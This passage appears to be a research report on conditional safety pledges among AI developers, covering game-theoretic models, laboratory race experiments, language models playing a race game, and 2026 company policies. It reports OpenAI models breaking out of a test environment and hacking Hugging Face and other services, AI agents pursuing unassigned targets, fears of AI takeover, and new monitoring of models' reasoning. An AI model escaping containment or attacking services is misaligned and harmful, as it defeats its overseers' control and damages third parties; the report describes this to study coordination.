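Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by making each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of its conduct. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (6 each if both cooperate, 5 each if both fight, and 7 for the fighter and 3 for the other if only one fights), two flexible lawyers bring their clients 6 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets 5, because both lawyers then fight.

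A spouse who cooperates without hiring a lawyer gets 3, because the other spouse's flexible lawyer cannot know what an unrepresented spouse will do and therefore fights. If developers made this kind of promise, a company that was careful but hadn't signed anything would not get restraint from the others in return.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game, some set of devices like these can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Players can also choose not to commit. The supported outcomes include full cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but also poor outcomes, since it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose tough lawyers. The devices are mathematical constructs, and Kalai and colleagues leave open which of them real people could use.

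With so many equilibria, the parties need to choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think a conversation beforehand, even a non-binding one, makes it fairly likely that the parties will choose the same equilibrium.

Parties that make conditional promises without first agreeing on terms can commit to incompatible ones. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. Whoever commits first forces the other to adapt, so each is tempted to commit before thinking it through. In one example, two systems resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness slightly differently and end up at war when they meet. Developers could do something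 similar by accident. If one defines holding back by training compute and the other by the resulting model's capability, a rival that trains a better model with the same compute has held back under the first definition but not the second. Each side could then honestly accuse the other of racing.

A trusted third party can settle such questions by holding both sides to one reading. It can also decide who goes first. In the race above, each developer would prefer that the other make an unconditional pledge. A fair lottery over who makes it would be worth 0.725 to the leader and 0.7 to the laggard on average, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 if neither makes one. Kalai and colleagues show that two parties can run such a lottery without a mediator. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and a contract assigns the roles one way if the numbers match and the other way if they don't, so neither party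 can change the odds through its choice of number.

### Only if all do, or if enough do

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose a procedure for many parties. They argue that countries free-ride under the Paris Agreement partly because most of its pledges are unconditional and the few conditional ones tend to be too vague to have much effect. Each country would pass a law stating how much it will cut its emissions for any level of cuts elsewhere, and that amount may not fall as others cut more. A fixed calculation would then find the largest set of cuts that all the laws allow, and each country would have to deliver its share. Because the calculation picks the largest set, two countries that each promise "we cut if you cut" would both have to cut.

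In one example, country A offers to cut its emissions by 1 gigatonne of carbon (GtC) for every 2 GtC cut globally, up to 10 GtC a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 GtC if the global cut is at least 30 GtC. The offers total 34 GtC, so all four become binding without a treaty.

If D refuses, the other three offers add up to only 26, which releases B and C from their promises. A then has nothing left to match, so the whole arrangement fails. If B and C had set their condition at 25, the three could have gone ahead without D, but D would have benefited from their cuts without making any itself.

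Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on the wording of the promises. A simple case from *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) helps to show this. Applied to safety, it has three developers, each with a payoff equal to the total amount of caution minus half the square of its own contribution. Without promises, each contributes 1 and gets 2.5. Together, they would do best if each contributed 3. The table gives their payoffs under three versions of the promise, assuming that a developer that refuses still contributes 1.

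| Each developer's promise | Payoff if all three sign | If one refuses: each signer's payoff | If one refuses: its own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, only if both others sign | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3, if at least one other signs | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 if both others sign, 1.5 if only one does | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The strict promise gives every developer a reason to sign, because refusing lowers a developer's payoff by 2, but it achieves nothing if one developer will never sign. The loose promise still applies when one developer refuses, but it rewards the refusal and leaves the two signers no better off than if they had promised nothing. The graduated promise keeps some of the benefit when one developer refuses, and still leaves that developer worse off than if it had signed. Heitzig and colleagues allow for offers with several steps of this kind.

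In the 2025 paper, promises to contribute only if all others do can support any outcome that everybody likes at least as well as having no promises, including many mediocre ones. Requiring that no group could do better by changing its promises together rules out the mediocre outcomes, but in some games it rules out every outcome. The paper also simulates three countries that take turns picking their favourite combination from the others' offers and replying with a counter-offer. Nearly all of 100 runs came close to an efficient outcome within 30 years.

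In Oechssler's (2026) *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, each player makes two offers per round, each conditional on the others' total contribution. One offer can preserve what the players have already achieved while the other proposes something better, so nobody has to risk the existing agreement to improve it. If no combination of offers is compatible, everyone falls back to business as usual. Players who care nothing about the others' contributions don't stop the rest from reaching an efficient outcome. Similar mechanisms have worked in laboratory groups of up to 15 people.

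In the earlier three-developer race, an unconditional pledge by the leader left the winner's safety at 0.2, because the other two raced each other. If the leader instead promises to cut safety only as far as it must to stay ahead of both, neither rival can win, so neither gains by being careless. The leader can then maintain full safety if the second developer's safety is at least 0.9 and the third's is at least 0.8. But if the third takes no precautions at all, the leader has to drop to 0.2, however careful the second is. This is in effect an "only if all do" promise, because the leader has to respond to whichever rival comes closest to passing it.

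Heitzig and colleagues see some advantages for early movers in a scheme like theirs, since early movers choose the units and terms in which others will want to reply. They also see a disadvantage for countries that already act unconditionally, because those countries have less left to offer. A developer that had already pledged full caution unconditionally would have the same disadvantage.

Their own tests are only partly encouraging. In a simple simulation, learning programs reached better outcomes with the mechanism than without it but fell short of the theoretical equilibrium. Results in a fuller climate model were mixed. All the simulations assumed that countries kept their promises.

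### Penalties for broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study what happens when developers can break their safety commitments in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Pairs of developers race for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which slightly reduce its earnings and keep its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at 1.5. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The model follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy those earning more.

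If the chance of disaster is 60%, two careful developers each earn about 51 a round, and two careless ones each earn about 31. When a careless developer is paired with a careful one, the careless one earns about 61 and the careful one almost nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster is below one in three, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones. If it is above 78%, caution spreads without any help.

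One remedy is a blanket sanction, which lets careful developers slow down any careless rival. It works in the dilemma range if it slows the rival a lot and burdens the developer imposing it only a little. But it also discourages risk-taking in the low-risk range, where taking risks would leave developers better off, and early on nobody may know which range a technology is in.

Han and colleagues' alternative lets each pair of developers agree in advance to be careful. Only a developer that signs and then cheats is penalized, so anyone may refuse to sign and race openly without penalty. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to sign, be careful with other signers, race against anyone who refuses, and punish cheats. At a 60% chance of disaster, a developer that refuses to sign earns a payoff of 31, instead of the 61 it would earn if its rival stayed careful.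 In the low-risk range, open risk-taking dominates and goes unpunished.

Pledges therefore did better than blanket sanctions at low risk, when sanctions slowed the punisher little and were strong enough to stifle developers, and in the dilemma range, when sanctions slowed the punisher too much to work on their own. Pledges still worked imperfectly in the dilemma range. Punishing a cheat cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If this slows the punisher by 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and still moves faster than the cheat. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops, and some developers start signing pledges they don't intend to keep. Signers can also leave the punishing to others. If an outside institution punishes cheats instead, no developer is slowed by having to punish and the results are similar, though weaker penalties protect less well in the dilemma range.

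In the model, a disaster hurts only the careless developer. So "over-regulation," as Han and colleagues use the term, means more caution than is best for the developers' own earnings. If a disaster also harmed rivals or the public, carelessness would be better for everybody under a narrower range of conditions, and the case for blanket sanctions would be stronger.

### How long there is to answer

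Between countries, the penalty for cheating may be that the other side starts racing again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long this threat can sustain a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because most of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these are left to use as the gap closes. Under the agreement, both countries stop advancing capability but continue safety research and pay for inspections, and either may restart if it finds the other cheating.

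With Gan's illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause before inspection costs and 1.0 from a race. If one country secretly advances while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. The threat to restart is credible because a country gets more from racing than from waiting while its rival advances. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time for the other to restart reaches 32%, since a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at 2.5. Detection doesn't have to be certain because, unlike the laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' race, a cheat here loses a lot if the other side finds out. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

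Neither country will accept inspections whose burden exceeds the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. That burden grows over time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up faster the later it started.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
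| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from pausing falls below the 1.0 that each country gets from racing, so the agreement can no longer hold, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to month 10.9. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, it rises to month 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

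Countries that are closer in strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for any agreement at the baseline inspection cost, but an agreement becomes possible at half that cost.

Extreme danger can also undermine the leader's threat to restart. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the underlying takeoff scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of inspection deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

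The values Gan assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are only examples. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries racing remains an equilibrium.

### Permission to race

A developer that promises caution on a condition also reserves the right to race if the condition fails, and such conditions often fail. If a promise depends on five rivals all holding back, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the condition holds only 59% of the time. The developer usually decides for itself whether the condition has failed, and it has a stake in the answer. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to assist a "value-aligned" rival left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified. If two developers each promise to hold back only if the other does, both can race and blame the other, so the promises may even make racing look respectable.

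The main reply is that unconditional promises often don't last. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader that has promised full safety does better by breaking its promise once the laggard overtakes it. Patell and Guest consider promises by the American government not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that such a promise is reassuring only if the government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. Otherwise, a government with bad intentions could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to break its promise. Intentions can also change when new people take charge. A conditional promise asks for less because it doesn't require anyone to keep losing to a rival that races. The leader with the rule above has no reason to break it.

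A developer can also promise an unconditional minimum and offer more if rivals hold back. Suppose the leader keeps its conditional rule but promises never to go below some floor, even if the laggard overtakes it. The laggard gets 0.5 by holding back and the floor minus 0.1 by undercutting the floor, so it still prefers to hold back if the floor is no higher than 0.6. Without the conditional offer, any fixed pledge between 0.2 and 0.6 would lead the laggard to overtake. The highest safe floor is Δ + 1 − e, so a leader whose rival dreads losing can promise very little unconditionally. At an enmity of 0.9, the floor can be at most 0.2.

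## Experiments in which one player moves first or falls behind

The models so far assume that a rival works out its best response to a pledge and follows it. Experimenters have tested how far real people do this, mostly with students or online volunteers playing for small sums. Some experiments let one player visibly choose before the others but involve no race, while others have players race but choose at the same time, without being able to make pledges.

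### Choosing first without a race

A typical experiment of the first kind gives four players some tokens each. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player, and a token given to the group pays 0.4 to each of the four. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6, so a selfish player gives nothing, whatever the others have done, and moving first should make no difference. (Varian's prediction that people contribute less in sequence applies where each extra contribution is worth less than the one before, which is not the case here.)

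The experimenters then pick one player at random to choose first and show that choice to the others. They call this player the leader, but this report uses "first mover" to avoid confusion with the technology leader. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled 14 such experiments, with 369 groups in all. Groups with a first mover gave significantly more than groups that chose simultaneously, and the difference lasted across rounds, which contradicts the prediction for selfish players. Some of the individual studies found no clear gain.

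Followers matched only part of what the first mover gave, so first movers gave more and earned less than followers. In the four-player game, a first mover who gives a token gets back 0.4, plus another 0.4 for each follower who gives one in response. Giving therefore breaks even only if, on average, half of the three followers respond in full. In a group of ten with the same return, one follower in six would be enough. Eisenkopf and Kölpin find that contributions rise with group size, although followers in larger groups respond less uniformly.

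One of the pooled studies, *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati and colleagues, 2007), also let some first movers exclude others from the group. Groups contributed more when they had a first mover, and more still when the first mover had this power. Followers still gave less than the first mover. When groups had to install a first mover themselves, only a minority managed it, even though groups that had one did much better. The race models predict the same reluctance among developers, since each would rather the other went first.

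### Pollution games

AI races more closely resemble a "public bad" game, in which each player gains by doing something that harms the others. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) had twelve groups of five play ten rounds with a first mover and ten without. Followers put 13% less into the harmful activity when a first mover set a good example. First movers benefited from this, but by less than they lost through their own restraint.

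*Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, a companion report by van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), gives the payoffs. Each player divides 20 tokens between a polluting and a clean project. Moving a token to the polluting project earns its owner an extra 0.2 and costs each of the other four players 0.1. Each player earns 8 if nobody pollutes and 4 if everybody puts all 20 tokens into pollution. In the 2003 experiment, the experimenters secretly told the first movers to put no more than 6 tokens into pollution. Players without a first mover put in 17.4 on average, and the instructed first movers put in 3. The table uses these averages and the 13% reduction to calculate each player's earnings.

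| Tokens in the polluting project | First mover earns | Each follower earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody 17.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.6 |
| First mover 3, followers still 17.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 25.5 |
| First mover 3, followers 15.1 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 27.3 |

The followers' response makes up for about a third of what the first mover gives up. The group gains more from the first mover's restraint than from the followers' response. Similarly, most of the fall in danger in Gan's race came directly from the restrained lab. The working-paper version of *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* reports that total payoffs were significantly higher with a first mover.

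In the companion study, the first movers in nine other groups could choose for themselves. For each token the first mover cut from pollution, the average follower cut 0.28 tokens. The first mover would have gained from restraint only if followers had cut at least 0.5. These first movers put in about as much as their followers, 15.9 tokens against 16.2, so they did not set an example of restraint. Pollution also rose from round to round, as free-riding usually does in such games.

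The same groups also played a version in which the first mover lost nothing by holding back. First movers held back more, putting in 12.3 tokens, but followers still put in 16.3. For each token the first mover cut, a follower cut only 0.15, compared with 0.28 when holding back was costly. Van der Heijden and Moxnes suggest that followers respond partly out of fairness, to a sacrifice they can see. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence is thin. If the effect is real, a promise to pause would influence rivals less when it came from a developer that was going to pause anyway.

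### When the first mover knows more

People may also follow because the first mover seems to know something. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated this motive from fairness. They had 192 students play in pairs. Each player either took 40 pence or chose an option that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with each value equally likely. Both players knew the value in some sessions, while only the first mover knew it in others.

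When both players knew, letting the second see the first's choice did not change total contributions or earnings. When only the first mover knew, showing the choice raised contributions by 50%. Followers copied 81% of decisions to contribute and 92% of decisions not to.

When the value was 30 pence, contributing helped the pair but cost the contributor 10 pence. First movers contributed 15% of the time when nobody could see their choice and 75% of the time when the follower could. At the copying rates above, contributing earned the first mover about 54 pence on average and refusing earned about 42, so setting an example was profitable, unlike in the pollution games.

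This matters for a pledge of caution because, in a stag hunt, whether a rival matches the pledge depends on its estimate of the danger. A developer that has seen worrying results in its own laboratory could raise that estimate by visibly accepting a disadvantage for the sake of caution. In the experiment, though, both players received the same return from a contribution, so the follower had little reason to suspect deception. A developer gains when its rival slows down, whether or not the danger is real, so the rival has more reason to be suspicious.

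Results also depend on how contributions combine. The free-riding theory is most accurate when one player's contribution makes another's less useful, as in the laboratory test of Varian's prediction. It is least accurate in the simpler games, where people reciprocate more than selfish players would, but seldom by enough to repay the first mover.

### Racing in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a prize for getting ahead, which none of these games has. Participants were recruited online and paired as rival companies, and 340 people completed the experiment. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 for a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe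 player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100, and tied companies split it. A winner or tied winner could lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

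These rules create a race much like the one-shot race without luck, in which a tiny lead wins everything. The table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from the rules.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 102 | 49 | 27 |
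| 90% | 59 | 97 | 12 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, racing in every round against a cautious rival is a mistake, but playing Unsafe for a single round is worthwhile because it wins the whole prize at a small risk. The cautious rival then gets a payoff of only about 9.

Participants chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. Excluding the first round, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting data: that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambles would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

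The rival's last move did predict a player's next one. When a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

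The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, an effect that only just reached significance. After a round in which both had been Unsafe, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which ignores the previous round's combination of moves, also links being ahead with more Unsafe play. People who often choose Unsafe get ahead because of it, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the habits that produced it. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

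Participants in this race seem to have responded to a rival's caution by being more cautious themselves, as players do when safety levels are strategic complements. But they were responding to the rival's most recent action rather than to a promise about its future actions.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They also measured how well the rival's last move predicted each player's next choice, compared with four other facts about the race, such as who was ahead.

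| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did but hardly reacted to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted much as people did but was far more cautious. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model nearly always played Unsafe when the risk was low and nearly always played Safe when the risk was high, so its rival's last move mostly reflected which version of the game the two copies were playing.

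People also varied more in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the human players. Play by both Claude models fell almost entirely into two of them, both of which began with both players choosing Safe.

In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for first and 33% when it was last, as the falling-behind account predicts. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. These descriptions affected choices more than anything in the game did. Changing the executive from the most risk-averse to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

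Some models also may not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Each model also played only against itself, so a cautious model always faced a cautious rival. The experiments therefore did not test whether it would match or exploit a different model's caution.

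### Adding a pledge to the race

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitment and monitoring to their game. The simplest way would be to add a pledge stage before the first round. The experimenters would pick one player in each pair at random and let that player choose between no pledge, an unconditional pledge to play Safe in every round, and a conditional pledge to play Safe until the rival doesn't and then copy the rival's last move. The software would show the pledge to the rival and enforce it. Other pairs would play without a pledge stage, for comparison.

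The two groups of experiments lead to different predictions about the unconditional pledge. If people reciprocate as they do in the leadership games, the rival will play Safe more often than the usual 44% of the time. If the rival calculates its best response, it will play Safe in every round but one and take the prize. Both responses would raise the average rate of Safe play, so the experimenters would also have to record who won. At a maximum risk of 60%, the exploited first mover would get 9 instead of the 27 that each player expects when both always race. At 90%, it would lose nothing by pledging, since each player expects only 7 when both always race.

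The conditional pledge should protect the first mover better. If a rival opened with Unsafe and then returned to Safe, the first mover would catch up and the race would end in a tie. At the 90% maximum, the rival would get about 53 from this, less than the 59 it would get by staying Safe. The rival could still play Unsafe late, hoping the race would end before the first mover responded. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players limited to four simple strategies. At the 90% maximum, the successful strategy was to start Safe and then copy the other player. At the lower risks, strategies that start Unsafe did better.

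Experimenters could change the game in three ways to answer questions that neither kind of experiment can. If the computer chose the pledge in some pairs, they could measure how rivals respond to the pledge itself, apart from the fact that careful people are more likely to make one. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that make players fall behind. In the present game, a setback hurts only the company that suffers it, so one player's caution doesn't make the other safer. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, the experimenters could see whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals match a pledge that they would otherwise exploit.

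## What developers have promised in public, and how rivals responded

The experimenters could compare groups that had a first mover with groups that did not. The AI industry has no such comparison group, so the public record shows only what developers promised and what their rivals did next. "Matching" is also ambiguous here, because a rival can copy a company's safety policy without slowing development.

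### Promises on paper

One of the oldest promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to step aside if a "value-aligned" project comes close to AGI before it does. *Mission culture values*, a web page that reproduces the clause, gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and none of OpenAI's main competitors adopted a similar clause. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, but it did not offer to do so alone.

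Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into danger levels, based on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and sets security and testing requirements for each. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety precautions. The promise applied whatever rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a catastrophe that AI might help to prevent. Anthropic said it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and compete on safety.

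Other companies adopted similar policies. In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk stayed "critical". Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish frameworks of their own, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks. This was eight months after the first company made such a promise.

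Rivals had matched less than it might appear, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The promises were also about precautions, so a company that finished its safety work quickly would never have to slow down. That makes them closer to a pledge to do safety work than to a pledge about the pace of development. In Gan's model, a pledge to do safety work leads labs to race a little harder.

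The first real tests of these commitments came in 2025. In May, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution under its own framework with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The two companies accepted similar burdens within two months of each other, but this may not mean that one influenced the other, because models of similar ability will cross similar thresholds at about the same time anyway.

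### Clauses for a rival that does not match

By 2025, the three leading developers all had safety policies under which some safeguards could depend on what rivals did. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own models would then add little risk. Google DeepMind called the safety of advanced AI a global public good and warned that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

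OpenAI said it would make such an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and that it would disclose any adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rest of the industry's. This last condition sets a minimum that falls if the industry's standards fall. If every developer had a clause of this kind, their conditions would be crossed in the way described earlier, and a single careless release could loosen all their policies at once.

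Anthropic's reason for its clause holds only if a single careless developer creates most of the danger, as in the two-country payoffs from Abraham and colleagues. If a second careless developer adds as much danger as the first, the remaining careful developers should keep their safeguards. Nobody knows which assumption is right for AI, and the answer may differ by type of danger. One freely available model that helps people make a weapon may do most of the harm that ten would do. But each laboratory building a system that could escape its control adds a separate risk.

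### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that competition with China put it out of reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, Amodei argued, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out. Both executives were describing a stag hunt, a situation in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do, and neither expected his condition to be met soon.

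In February Anthropic replaced its scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

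The three-developer race supports this argument, since a pledge by the leader alone did not make the outcome safer. But by then the other leading companies had published frameworks and signed the Seoul promises. Anthropic evidently did not think this meant they would stop if it did.

In place of that promise, Anthropic committed to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This fits the models in one respect, since a leader with a wide enough gap can be cautious without losing the lead. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and it may not lead for long. Investors quoted by Reuters in September 2026 expected the lead to change hands repeatedly as each company released new models.

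### OpenAI stops first

OpenAI, which had usually seemed the less cautious of the two, was the next company to slow down. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's own framework.

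OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to see how the models behaved. New monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, and staff had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI had no agreement with anyone else to do the same, and it did not make its measures conditional on what rivals did.

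Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report a few days earlier, arguing that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Axios wrote that OpenAI had blinked first. Anthropic's position was consistent with a safety bar, under which a company slows down only when its own precautions fall short. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended OpenAI's pause on the same principle, saying that pacing should give a developer enough time to meet a safety bar and need not be a fixed delay.

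A rival with its precautions in place therefore has no reason to match such a pause, and it gains two weeks on the developer that paused. The advantage was small, because OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and said the pause affected only later releases. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had already told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

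OpenAI's account of the danger may have influenced rivals more than the example it set. In the paired experiment by Potters and colleagues, followers copied a first mover who knew something they did not. OpenAI had disclosed that its own systems had attacked other companies, and this was easy to believe because it hurt OpenAI's reputation.

### The September essay

Amodei made the most prominent appeal for restraint on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack showed a group of AI agents pursuing targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet, and wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack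 had happened to it. The essay does not give the August pause as a reason for changing course.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

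Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government support because some coordination between companies is legally difficult, presumably under antitrust laws that forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back. Amodei also asked governments to make rivals match the first step, which suggests he had limited confidence that rivals would do so voluntarily.

This order is consistent with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where outside monitoring can come before any promise about pace and makes such a promise easier to believe. Evaluators who report only to the public or to a regulator would have the same effect, as long as rivals learn of a breach before it produces a large lead.

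Rivals quickly voiced support. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, posted that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff the company was considering a slower pace. Neither specified when or by how much development would slow. Altman's support was not simply a response to the essay, because his interest predates it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote on September 11 that Altman had raised a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival laboratories, at a staff meeting.

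### Commercial pressure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, nine days before Amodei's essay appeared. A week after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic had called for a slowdown but was under pressure to speed up, partly because it was preparing to go public.

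Reuters gave some measures of that pressure. Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expense company Ramp, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that directs software developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Anthropic still had more revenue, at an annual rate of over $65 billion against $40 billion for OpenAI, and some investors doubted that Astra seriously threatened Anthropic.

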